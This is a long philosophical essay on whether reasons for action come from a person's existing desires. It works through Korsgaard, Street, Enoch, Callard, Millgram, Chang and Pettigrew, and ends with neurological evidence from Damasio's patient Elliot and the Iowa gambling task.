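Korsgaard admits that the opening steps don't rule out the knight. They show that a person needs some law for her choices, but not whom that law must take into account. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason has a law of a kind, and so does an egoist who considers only the interests of her own life. Kant's moral law is more demanding because it requires us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Korsgaard needs the last two steps to reach it.

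Korsgaard's case for valuing one's own humanity is a version of a regress argument she finds in Kant. The concert is worth going to because Nadia loves music, but we can then ask why her loving it should count for anything. As Korsgaard understands him, Kant answers that we take things to be important because they are important *to us*, and must therefore take ourselves to be important. Frankfurt ended his regress of importance with the bare fact of what a person cares about. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who stops there already assumes that their own caring has some authority. In a later paper, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard writes that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we "express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves".

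A Humean can resist this. Hunger makes a meal worth having, but nobody has to value being hungry. Nadia's capacity to care might likewise explain why the concert is worth going to without being something she values. Korsgaard would say that hunger is a desire like any other, whereas Nadia's humanity entitles her to treat any desire as a reason. That is a real difference, but it is persuasive only if Nadia needs such an entitlement. Street, for one, tests each of a person's values against her other values and doesn't look for something further to justify them all.

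Another problem is that a belief Nadia must hold in order to act could still be false. Korsgaard infers that human beings *are* valuable from the claim that we must endorse our humanity. She can do so because she thinks calling something a reason just means that it survives reflection, so if we cannot avoid endorsing something, there is no further fact we could be wrong about. An objectivist would not accept this account of reasons.

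### From my humanity to yours

Critics most often reject the final step. Suppose Nadia values her humanity and her brother values his. Consistency requires her to admit that his desires give *him* reasons, just as hers give her reasons, but it doesn't require her to treat his reasons as her own. Their reasons might be separate and conflict indefinitely. Williams made this objection to a similar argument by Alan Gewirth.

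Korsgaard agrees that consistency isn't enough, and adds that even if it were, it would give Nadia a duty to herself, when she should owe it to her brother. She argues that reasons were never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be understandable, even in principle, to only one person, because nothing would then count as using its words wrongly. She thinks the same is true of reasons. To call something a reason is to lay down a rule that someone could break, and if a person can bind herself by such a rule, it must be possible for her to bind others in the same way.

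She supports this with everyday examples. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. When a student asks to talk and a teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to be making one decision together rather than consulting two private lists of reasons and announcing the results. Or suppose that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it, not merely dislike it. You would think that your tormentor had an obligation to stop simply because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too.

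The comparison with language may show that other people must be able to *understand* any reason I have, but Korsgaard needs it to show that they must also share that reason. Nadia understands perfectly well why her brother wants company, and a torturer may understand his victim's pleas, so both can hear the words as words.

The appeal to resentment is more effective, because most of us think that people who hurt us have a reason to stop, whether or not they care about us. Anyone who thinks this can't easily say that only her own concerns give her reasons. But the argument works only if she thinks this. A thoroughgoing egoist could hate being tormented, do everything possible to stop it, and never claim that the tormentor had any reason to stop. Korsgaard replies that anyone who listens to the argument has already admitted that she is one person among others. That may be true, but she can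 admit that without admitting that others have a claim on her help.

If the argument succeeds, even Gibbard's coherent Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people. It doesn't follow that Nadia should give up the concert. Korsgaard says her lectures leave open which obligations we have and what to do when they conflict.

### Taking the means to one's ends

Kantians also argue that Humeans rely on a norm that doesn't come from anyone's desires. If Nadia wants to see her brother and the last tram leaves at seven, a Humean will say that she has a reason to catch it. This seems to presuppose a general rule, "take the means to your ends", which applies to everyone, even people with no end that catching the tram would serve. If one norm can bind people regardless of what they want, perhaps others can too.

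Dreier, who hoped to use decision theory as a theory of practical reason, argued in a 1997 paper that the rule could not get its authority from a desire. Suppose Nadia wants to see her brother and knows that she must catch the tram, but is not moved to catch it. Giving her a further desire, to take the means to her ends, would not help. Catching the tram would be a means to satisfying that desire too, and she isn't moved to take the means to what she desires. Adding yet another desire would fail for the same reason.

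This resembles a puzzle in Lewis Carroll's fable *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, that if the other two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, and so on without end. *Constructivism and particularism* observes that many philosophers find an important lesson in the fable, though it is less clear what that lesson is. The usual answer is that a rule of inference can't be just another premise, and Dreier draws the parallel lesson that the means-end rule can't be just another desire.

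Dreier therefore grants the Kantian one norm that holds whatever a person wants, the means-end rule. But he thinks it is a special case, because without it no desire could give anyone a reason to do anything. Moral principles don't have this status, since someone who cares nothing for others can still reason from her ends to the means. This response seems right. A Humean has to give up the claim that no norm could be independent of desire, but the Kantian still has to show that moral norms are as indispensable as the means-end rule.

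Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, tries to show that they are. She argues that Kant misunderstood the means-end rule when he supposed that its force comes from our desire for the end. On her account, *willing* the end gives us a reason to take the means. Someone who wants to be healthy may have no reason to exercise until she makes health her aim. If she had a duty to stay healthy, she would have a reason to exercise even if she didn't want to be healthy. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely desires. Frankfurt's example of a sudden urge to shoot his son illustrates this.

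But if exercise turns out to be so unpleasant that she stops wanting to be healthy, she seems free to give up exercising, which suggests that the desire mattered all along. Korsgaard answers that a desire may lead someone to consider an aim, and losing the desire may lead her to drop the aim, but only the aim creates the requirement.

Korsgaard thinks that to will an end is to make oneself its cause. Means are the causes available to us, so someone who wills an end is committed to taking the means to it. Causes also operate according to laws, so that person is equally committed to acting on some law of their own. Korsgaard concludes that the means-end rule and Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on maxims one can will as universal laws, have the same basis. But in her earlier lectures she allowed that an egoist also has a kind of law. So even if the parallel shows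 that agents need principles, it doesn't show that those principles must take everyone into account.

She also argues, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that the rule that we must take the means to our ends binds us only if there are also principles about which ends to adopt. Someone who drops each aim as soon as pursuing it becomes tiresome never breaks the rule, because she never has an end whose means she is refusing to take. If our ends were just whatever we most wanted at the moment, and we always did what we most wanted, none of us could break it. A Humean can answer that ends are more stable than this. Someone who cares about her health, in Frankfurt's sense, can fail to act on that end even if there is no principle that health is worth having.

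Finlay suspects that there is no such norm. In *Against All Reason?* he requires that it be reasonable to expect people to comply with the norm and possible for them not to, and he argues that every interpretation fails one of these tests. If an "end" is anything a person desires, she can easily ignore the means, but doing so may be reasonable. If it is something she wholeheartedly wills, we can expect her to take the means, but if she doesn't, we may doubt that she really willed it. Korsgaard replies that people can will things badly, much as a builder can put up a house that lets in the rain. This allows for failure but leaves it somewhat vague when a person has an end.

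### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defended universal reasons differently, by claiming that fully informed people with coherent desires would all want the same things. If he is right, ideally rational versions of Nadia and her brother would agree about whether she should visit.

The agreement has to hold for every possible agent. Suppose everyone alive happened to want only as much pleasure in the world as possible. Their agreement would be an accident, and in a world where people wanted something else, the moral facts would be different. Smith therefore needed to explain why reasoning itself would lead people to agree. He suggested that as they argued about what is desirable, their beliefs would converge, and that coherence would bring their desires into line with those beliefs.

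Richard Joyce objected that the desires people end up with depend on the desires they start with. Smith now agrees that his argument for convergence failed. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them, and makes his own moral views and desires fully coherent, but they still disagree. To say which of them reasons from credible premises, we would need to know what is desirable, which we were supposed to learn from convergence.

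This doesn't prove that ideal reasoners would disagree, but without an argument for convergence, Joyce's position looks more plausible. People can correct many of their desires by becoming better informed and more coherent, and still want different things.

Smith still believes in universal moral reasons, but he now starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that is good at living off its host. An agent is something that forms beliefs about the world and acts to satisfy its desires, and Smith thinks an ideal agent would have these capacities as fully and reliably as possible. He hopes to derive moral requirements that bind all agents capable of reflection from the best account of such an agent. But it isn't obvious that agents have reason to meet this standard, just as it isn't obvious that a tapeworm,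 if it could think, would have reason to be a good parasite.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch put that question to everyone who tries to derive norms from the nature of agency, an approach known as *constitutivism*. He grants for the sake of argument that Korsgaard is right about what action involves, but imagines someone who replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim or commitment that is supposed to generate the norms. Enoch asks why this person should be an agent instead.

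Enoch compares agency to chess. Anyone playing chess aims at checkmate, and this determines which moves are good. But if the building is about to collapse, the fact that advancing a rook is the best move doesn't settle what the player should do. The rules matter only if there is a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only if we have a reason to be agents, and that the norms can't supply that reason themselves.

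Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from a game. A person can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it. But asking for reasons and weighing them is itself an exercise of agency, so someone who asks whether to be an agent is already one. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or killing themselves, but if they decide to do so, they act as agents until it happens.

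Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. A man falling from a great height can't stop, and it makes little sense to ask whether he should be falling. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also thinks that talk of inescapability is a mistake. I have to start in my office to leave it, but I can still leave. He instead distinguishes two people who might ask Enoch's question.

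If an agent asks why she should be an agent, the norms of agency can provide an answer. They may even give her excellent reasons to stop being one, temporarily by accepting a general anaesthetic or permanently by throwing herself on a grenade to save her friends. The norms keep their authority even when following them means they will no longer apply to her. If a shmagent asks, there is nothing to answer, because a being that can't act for reasons doesn't have any. We don't think that squirrels have overlooked a reason to behave differently. On Silverstein's account, constitutivists can say that to be a reason is just to stand in the right relation to the aim of action, so they don't need a further reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen argues similarly, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody had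 any reason to be an agent.

These replies seem to work against a shmagent who can't reason at all. But indifferent Nadia deliberates, gives reasons and asks for them, which is all that agency means in Ferrero's paper. If being an agent requires no more than this, nobody can sensibly ask her why she should be one, but it is doubtful that being one commits her to valuing her brother's humanity. If being an agent does include that commitment, Nadia may be a much more familiar kind of shmagent, one who reasons perfectly well without it. She can then ask what she is missing, and telling her that she doesn't count as an agent won't help.

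### Does practical reason as such have any content?

Korsgaard and Street disagree largely about how much follows from practical reasoning "as such", the capacity that every agent shares. Korsgaard derives moral principles from it, while Street derives reasons from each person's particular values. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) argues that they have overlooked a third possibility.

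In Walden's example, a man called Igor challenges someone to a duel over an insult and later waits patiently in a queue at a museum. He sees the row of people as something to wait in, and walking to the front never occurs to him. He doesn't weigh the benefits of orderly queues or the disapproval he would face for pushing in, as we might expect if we explained his actions by what he values. The code of honour he grew up with shapes his thinking more widely, affecting which acts look cowardly to him and which replies to an insult he considers.

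Walden compares these norms to the grammar of a language. Grammar gives form to whatever a speaker wants to say. She can't change it by deciding to, and it makes sense only as something she shares with other speakers. It isn't part of language as such, since languages differ, but it isn't one of her aims either. Street might reply that "valuing", in her broad sense, already includes the norms Igor has absorbed. Walden thinks that using the word so broadly would hide an important difference in how these norms guide him.

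Walden argues that factors like these can help determine which judgements about reasons are correct for a person. If so, Nadia might have a reason to visit that comes neither from her particular values nor from agency as such. Perhaps she grew up among people who visit relatives in hospital as automatically as Igor queues, and she still sees the visit as the thing to do, although she has no feeling for her brother. But the same reasoning could give Igor a reason to fight his duel. It also wouldn't give Nadia a reason if she had never absorbed the norm, and Korsgaard wanted to show that she would have one even then.

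## Whether we can have reasons to start caring about something new

Even if neither Nadia's upbringing nor her being an agent gives her a reason to care about her brother, she might come to care about him. People often come to love things they were once indifferent to, such as opera, a profession or the idea of having children. Some take classes and put up with boredom to get there, and they seem to have reasons for doing so. According to the starting-point claim, those reasons must come from what they already cared about.

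Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma, which she adapts from Galen Strawson's work on moral responsibility. Suppose I value E and come to value M because M is a means to E. Then I have only worked out what my old values implied. Suppose instead that I used to hate M. I could have given up E, so why did I embrace M? If I valued E more than I hated M, my old values settled the matter after all. If nothing settled it, I adopted M at random, and the change was luck. In general:

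1. A new value either follows from values the person already has or it does not.
2. If it does, she has not acquired a really new value.
3. If it does not, she had no reason to acquire it, and the change is not her own doing.
4. So nobody acquires a really new value for a reason.

Working out what one's values imply can take years and change a person greatly. Callard grants this, but asks how the person acquired the values she started with. The same dilemma then arises for an earlier self, and eventually for a child too young to shape herself.

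Frankfurt, who thinks love is involuntary, could accept the conclusion and say that we have reasons only once we love something. This is believable for the parents of a newborn but harder to believe for someone who spends two years learning to enjoy string quartets.

### The music student

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts two changes she made in her life. She gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food made her a bad guest, and she even tried to enjoy the meat. She already valued hospitality, and the change followed from that value. She calls this *self-cultivation*. When she set out to become a classicist, she could have said only that she hoped for something like "a fulfilling life". She composed Greek prose, memorised dates and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin,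 and only gradually began to see what was good about classics. She calls this *aspiration*, working to acquire a value that one grasps only in part.

*Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) describes Callard's main example, a student in a music appreciation class. The student wants a good grade, and promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. She would not be happy to get the grade without learning anything about music, unlike a classmate who wanted only the grade. But she isn't a music lover either, since a music lover wouldn't need the chocolate.

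If the student says she is listening to the symphony "because music is valuable", she is pretending to love it more than she does. If she says "for the grade", she makes herself sound like her classmate. She doesn't simply have both reasons either, because that would describe a music lover who has strangely enrolled in a class for beginners. Callard concludes that she acts on a single reason with two "faces". One face consists of things that appeal to her now, such as the grade. The other is the value of music, which only the person she is trying to become will fully appreciate. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*, because it anticipates a better one. The student can act rationally on it even though she knows she can't yet state it properly.

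Callard tries to escape the dilemma by changing which self sets the standard. The dilemma assumes that only a person's earlier values could justify her later ones. On Callard's view, the student's efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the later self who loves music. This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the present, because the student's current desires and ideas can still cause everything she does. Philosophers often compare a person revising her values to sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. Callard accepts the comparison, but points out that sailors who never reach land could still turn a rowing boat into a trireme.

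*Proleptic Reasons* (2016) argues that reasons to learn to value something new are not internal reasons in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one has. A student who is trying to like music more already likes it a little, but that liking gives her a reason to listen when she feels like it and doesn't explain why she tries to like music more. Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, but the student can't yet imagine what she is missing. Saying that something merely caused her to change would leave out her own part in the change, including her practice, her doubts about whether she was getting it right, and her requests for help.

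Katsafanas thinks that ordinary reasons explain all this. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind, got him outdoors and gave him a challenge. As it became easier, he noticed new things to like, such as his control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved running itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. He also denies that a reason with two inseparable parts must be of a special kind. A good athlete wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him, and nobody finds that mysterious. The student's ignorance is ordinary too, since most of us understand our goals imperfectly. She can say that music seems valuable to her, and that people she respects love it.

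This shows that the student can understand her own motives. But running served several things that Katsafanas already valued. Callard's example of Bill is harder to explain by what he already values. Bill takes up classical music although it won't relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from his other projects. If he already has a desire that explains this, it is presumably a desire to become someone who loves music.

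### Would wanting to love music be enough?

A Humean can say that this desire alone gives the student an internal reason to take the class, since the class is a means to an end she already has. The love she acquires is still new, because it is about music, whereas the old desire was about herself. Similarly, someone can want to fall in love before she loves anyone. This seems to me the best Humean reply to the dilemma, because it shows that a new value can result from an old desire without being contained in it.

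We still need to explain why she wants to love music in particular. Callard points out that if she only wanted new preferences of some kind, she would have the same reason to have a child or to emigrate. If she wants to seem cultured, her motive is more like her classmate's than it first appeared. And if she wants to love music because it is worth loving, her desire depends on her partial grasp of its value. A pill that made her adore whatever came on the radio would satisfy a bare wish to love music, but she would probably refuse it, because she wants to hear what is good in the music.

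The Humean can include this in the desire, so that the student wants to love music for what is good in it. That desire makes her efforts rational even if she is wrong about music. But it doesn't show that she has learned anything, and neither does her later self's approval. A recruit to a cult may also begin with a faint sense that the cult has something of value, rely on mentors, and end up certain that joining was worthwhile. Callard sets such cases aside by considering only changes for the better. So the student's later self has authority because she is right about music, which fits the objective view better than the Humean one. A Humean would have to distinguish the student from the recruit in some other way, perhaps by pointing to the friends and the honesty that the recruit used to care about and gave up.

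Even on Callard's account, the student starts with some appreciation of music. Callard compares this early appreciation to the "spongy mud of a swamp" that supports someone reaching for firm ground. Similarly, Nadia may have a proleptic reason to go and sit with her brother, however awkwardly, but only if she has at least a faint sense that she is missing something by not being close to him.

### Learning from pleasure

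Nadia might also visit for an unrelated reason, perhaps because a neighbour pays her to deliver a parcel to the ward, and find to her surprise that she enjoys being with her brother. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) argues that experiences like this can teach us what to want. His example is Michelle, who looked after office plants. She tried to save a tree that had lost almost all its leaves, because replacing it would have cost her company money. When the tree recovered, she was so thrilled that she decided her next job would involve caring for living things.

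Millgram compares pleasure with observation. If I open the refrigerator and see milk, I believe there is milk there without inferring it from my other beliefs. Without beliefs of this kind, every belief would need another to support it. He thinks pleasure is similarly a judgement, not inferred from other desires, that what one is experiencing is desirable. Michelle could then generalise from the tree to other living things, much as we generalise from what we observe. His central case of pleasure is the feeling that a task is going well and that even hard work comes easily; he doesn't mean a particular sensation. Displeasure can be just as informative. Pat, a dancer who supported herself as a waitress, lost job after job and cried all the time. She took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, and on the first day of another job she quit before taking an order.

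The obvious Humean response is that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and found a new way to get it. Millgram replies that this mistakes the evidence, pleasure, for the goal. Inquiry usually leaves us convinced of more things, but we inquire because we want truth. Someone who wanted only conviction could seek out persuasive salesmen, but he would find them less convincing once he remembered that he had come just to be convinced. Pleasures also become hollow when we stop believing their objects are good in any way. And if Michelle had cared only about her own pleasure, she wouldn't really have cared about the trees.

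People agree much more about what is in a refrigerator than about what is enjoyable. Millgram answers that different things are desirable for different people, so their pleasures should differ. He explains boredom the same way, since the twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first. These answers are reasonable, but they make pleasure hard to check. If I doubt that there is milk, someone else can look, but if Nadia enjoys her brother's company and her cousin Viktor doesn't, it is hard to say what would show that either had misjudged it. A Humean may say instead that Nadia has discovered something about herself, or that spending time with him gave her a new desire.

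Both interpretations are a problem for the starting-point claim, at least as Frankfurt states it. Nadia's new concern didn't follow from her old ones, which were about a parcel and some money. It wasn't arbitrary either, because she acquired it in response to what the visit was like.

### Creating a reason by commitment

Millgram also argues that desires do not give us reasons by themselves. Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, examines that argument, which depends on whether we can desire things at will. Ruth Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, gives the will a larger role. She holds that some reasons are given to us and that we create others by an act of will. The painfulness of an experience, for example, is plausibly a given reason to avoid it. But given reasons may not settle whether someone should work on Wall Street or become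 a teacher. She can then commit herself to teaching, which makes certain considerations reasons for her, and she may then have most reason to teach. Chang thinks this explains why equally rational people can have most reason to lead very different lives.

In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) applies the idea to love. She thinks that lovers' commitment itself gives them their special reasons, rather than triggering a norm that already existed. By contrast, if I promise to meet you, I have a reason to turn up because there is already a norm that people should keep their promises.

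Chang's view is a *hybrid* because given reasons come first, and commitment can create reasons only when given reasons fail to settle the choice. They may fail to settle it because the options are equally good, or because no common measure ranks them. A torturer therefore can't create a reason to continue just by willing it, since he has decisive given reasons to stop. In *Externalism about reasons and the problem of reasonable disagreement*, Dalsotto (2026) defends this view because it lets well-informed and sincere people reach different conclusions without being irrational, while most reasons remain objective.

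The restriction depends on what the given reasons are, however. If they all came from a person's desires, the coherent Caligula's given reasons would favour cruelty. If he were torn between two ways of being cruel, he could even create a further reason for one of them by committing himself to it. To rule this out, Chang needs given reasons that apply to him regardless of what he wants.

Commitment also seems to come too late to explain how someone starts to care. Callard makes this point against Michael Bratman, who has a similar view about choices that our values leave open. She uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. Committing himself to his mother may settle how he should live, but he was torn only because he already cared about her. If everything indifferent Nadia cares about favours the concert and there are no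 other given reasons, her choice is already settled, so she can't even create a reason to visit her brother by committing herself to him.

### When a choice changes the preferences

Decision theorists evaluate a choice against a set of preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices leave us without such a set. In a passage quoted in a review of the book, she gives two reasons. A person can't know what certain kinds of experience will be like before having them, so she can't say how much she will value them. The experience may also change what she prefers. Krister Bykvist asks whether someone deciding about parenthood should consult her present, career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become. Each self's preferences might be consistent, so the axioms of decision theory don't determine which she should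 follow.

Paul suggests that people choose instead by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This doesn't require them to predict what they can't know in advance. But it is open to Callard's objection that a wish for new preferences is as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child.

Perhaps people seldom make such choices all at once. Thomason, in a review of *Aspiration*, notes that people who decide to become parents have usually imagined it, learned about it and spent time with children beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes a similar point about love, which may transform people over decades together but doesn't do so at the first coffee or dinner. Gradual change lets a person know more about what is coming, but it doesn't settle whether her old or new preferences should count if they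 still conflict.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that they should all count. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, and he suggests that a person treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves. She should use her present beliefs about what is likely, but take a weighted average of the selves' utilities:

U = w₁ × u(past) + w₂ × u(present) + w₃ × u(future), where the weights add up to 1

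His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would give her little freedom to direct herself, which she would dislike given her current values. But she expects that the job would lead her to value conformity.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. If all three selves count equally, police work scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and she should join the police. If her future self has a weight of only 0.2, police work scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, and she should choose conservation. The two jobs tie when that weight is 0.25.

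Pettigrew thinks a person may reasonably give less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones. Otherwise it could be rational to learn to like living in an oppressive society instead of trying to improve it, and he finds that conclusion intolerable. In another of his examples, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that at retirement he will want his children to have it. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight they get.

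The calculation also requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. For one person at one time, doubling every utility doesn't change which option is best. But if we double only the future police officer's 18, the weight she needs falls from a quarter to less than an eighth. Pettigrew therefore has to defend comparisons of utility between selves, which ordinary decision theory doesn't need.

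Pettigrew's rule also depends on how outcomes are described. In one example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides the first outcome according to whether Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0, which reverses the advice. His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. As with Broome's Maurice, we have to know what someone cares about before we can apply the mathematics.

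Under this rule, Aneri's future self counts because she is one of Aneri's selves, whether or not she has learned anything. She may value conformity only because she has got used to it. A music student's later self may instead have come to hear something that was in the music all along, but the student would get the same advice under the rule if her numbers and weights were the same as Aneri's. Aneri could give less weight to a self produced by mere habit, but she would then be relying on her present view of which changes are improvements, and her future self as a police officer might not share that view.

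## Evidence from psychology and neurology

Pettigrew's rule needs a number for how much each of Aneri's selves wants each job, so it assumes that her preferences are fairly definite. Other arguments in the dispute make assumptions about how people come to act, for instance that a belief never moves anyone without a desire. Some experiments bear on these factual claims. Experiments cannot show what counts in favour of visiting a lonely brother, but they may show that an argument about reasons relies on a false assumption about people.

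### A man who knew but did not feel

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), describes a patient he calls Elliot, known in most medical papers as E.V.R. A brain tumour left Elliot with damage to both frontal lobes, especially the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Afterwards he tried one business after another, ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He divorced, briefly married a woman his family disapproved of, and divorced again. According to *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), he could take hours to decide where to dine because he went through each restaurant's seating plan and menu. Yet his IQ was in the superior range, and he easily passed the tests that usually reveal frontal damage.

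Damasio admits that he was slow to notice anything odd about Elliot's feelings. Elliot described his ruin so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more from the story than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown in an experiment, Elliot remarked that topics that used to stir him no longer did.

Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver used five tasks to test whether Elliot had forgotten how people ought to behave. Elliot had to think of ways to calm a spouse whose flowerpot someone had broken, and to say what might happen after a bank teller handed over too much money. He also had to explain how a newcomer might make friends, predict how scenes in cartoons would turn out, and decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. He did at least as well as the comparison group on the first four tasks, and his moral reasoning on the last was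 at an advanced level. But at the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio points out that only the last task required a choice, and that in real life other people respond to what we do, which forces us to choose again. Elliot may also be unusually well informed for someone with his injury. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal signs. So some patients may behave badly partly because they misread people.

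Still, Damasio found the same combination of poor decisions and flattened emotion in all twelve patients he had studied with this kind of damage. He suspects that Elliot's "cold-bloodedness" kept him from giving different options different values. If so, a person can know the facts, foresee the consequences and reason well about right and wrong, and still lack something he needs in order to choose sensibly.

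Elliot's case doesn't show that Hume was right, because both Humeans and objectivists can explain it. Elliot still had desires. He wanted to start businesses, and he collected junk, but he seemed to lack a stable sense of which things mattered more. A Humean can say that options no longer differed much in value for him because he no longer cared much about any of them. An objectivist can say that we normally appreciate what matters through feeling, and that losing feeling doesn't show that value depends on it, just as going blind doesn't show that shapes depend on sight.

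The brain damage also does not explain why Elliot's choices count as bad. If he still wanted financial security, everyone in the dispute can agree that he had a reason to listen to his friends. If he had stopped caring about his savings and everything they could buy, they would disagree about him as they do about Darwall's depressed man.

Damasio also discusses a patient who suffered severe frontal damage around the time of birth. He was not stupid, but he never acquired normal social behaviour. Rewards and punishments seemed to have little influence on him, and his pleasures and pains were short-lived. This is roughly what we should expect if Millgram is right that people learn what to want partly from pleasure and displeasure. But the patient had lost so much of his frontal lobes that many other explanations are possible.

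### Four decks of cards

Ordinary tests did not detect what was wrong with Elliot, so Damasio's group devised one that did. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes the test. Each player received $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card paid something, but some also carried a penalty, and the players did not know in advance which cards had penalties or how large they would be.

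| Decks | Pay per card | Pay for ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Over 100 cards, the 44 healthy players and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain came to prefer decks C and D. Elliot and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Elliot did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that.

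The patients did react to losses. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but then returned to it. When the experimenters reversed the game, so that the penalties came at once and the rewards later, immediate losses influenced the patients more than later gains. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were unresponsive to future consequences, whether good or bad. One possible explanation was that they could picture what would happen later, but the picture had no positive or negative value for them. Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* is that bodily responses, which we may not notice, normally supply this value.

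In 1997 Bechara's group reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, even before they could say what was wrong with those decks. This suggested that feeling guides people before they have any reasons they could state. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment with healthy players in 2004. They got the original results when they asked the original questions, but more probing questions revealed that most players already knew a good deal about which decks were better. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) found that players improved as they came to understand the decks, and that their improvement did not follow differences in their bodily responses.

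Bechara (2005) replied that Maia and McClelland had neither tested patients nor measured sweating, and that patients who understand the game still play it badly. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, offers a simpler explanation of the patients' results. The bad decks look best at first, so a player has to unlearn an early preference, and people with this damage find it hard to change their choices when something stops being rewarding. That difficulty might explain their scores without any appeal to feeling.

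The card game is therefore weak evidence that unnoticed feelings guide healthy people's choices. But the criticism doesn't show that knowing what to do is enough to make people do it. Maia and McClelland (2005) observe that players in their own study reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

Other experiments make it doubtful that these patients have simply lost their emotions. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage are unusually willing, in imaginary dilemmas, to push a man in front of a trolley to save more people, which suggests that the idea doesn't upset them. But they are also more likely than others to turn down an unfair share of real money, apparently out of anger.

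Two studies come closer to Nadia's situation. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (2018), people without this damage gave more money to a man who was suffering than to one who was not, and patients with the damage did not. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), people chose between resting and making an effort to win rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. The 25 patients with ventromedial damage made less effort for the other person than either the 40 healthy people or the 15 patients with damage elsewhere. However, patients with damage towards the outer side of the region were more helpful than those with damage elsewhere.

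These results show that a person's willingness to help depends partly on a particular part of the brain. They don't show that a patient who is unmoved by someone's suffering has no reason to help. Korsgaard would say that a reason has to move us only insofar as we are rational, and an injury can interfere with our rationality, as a bad argument can. But if a patient can reason about morality as well as Elliot did and still not act on it, it is less plausible that better reasoning alone would make an indifferent person act, as an optimistic Kantian might hope.

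### Knowing what is worth doing and not starting

Apathy, in the clinical sense of a loss of motivation, is much more common than Elliot's condition. It often accompanies Parkinson's, Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease. One patient in *A Cognitive-Behavioral Model of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2024) says of a chore, "I know I should be doing it", but puts it off. The patient would even like to go for a walk, but hardly sees the point, because putting on shoes and a jacket seems such an effort and exhaustion afterwards seems certain.

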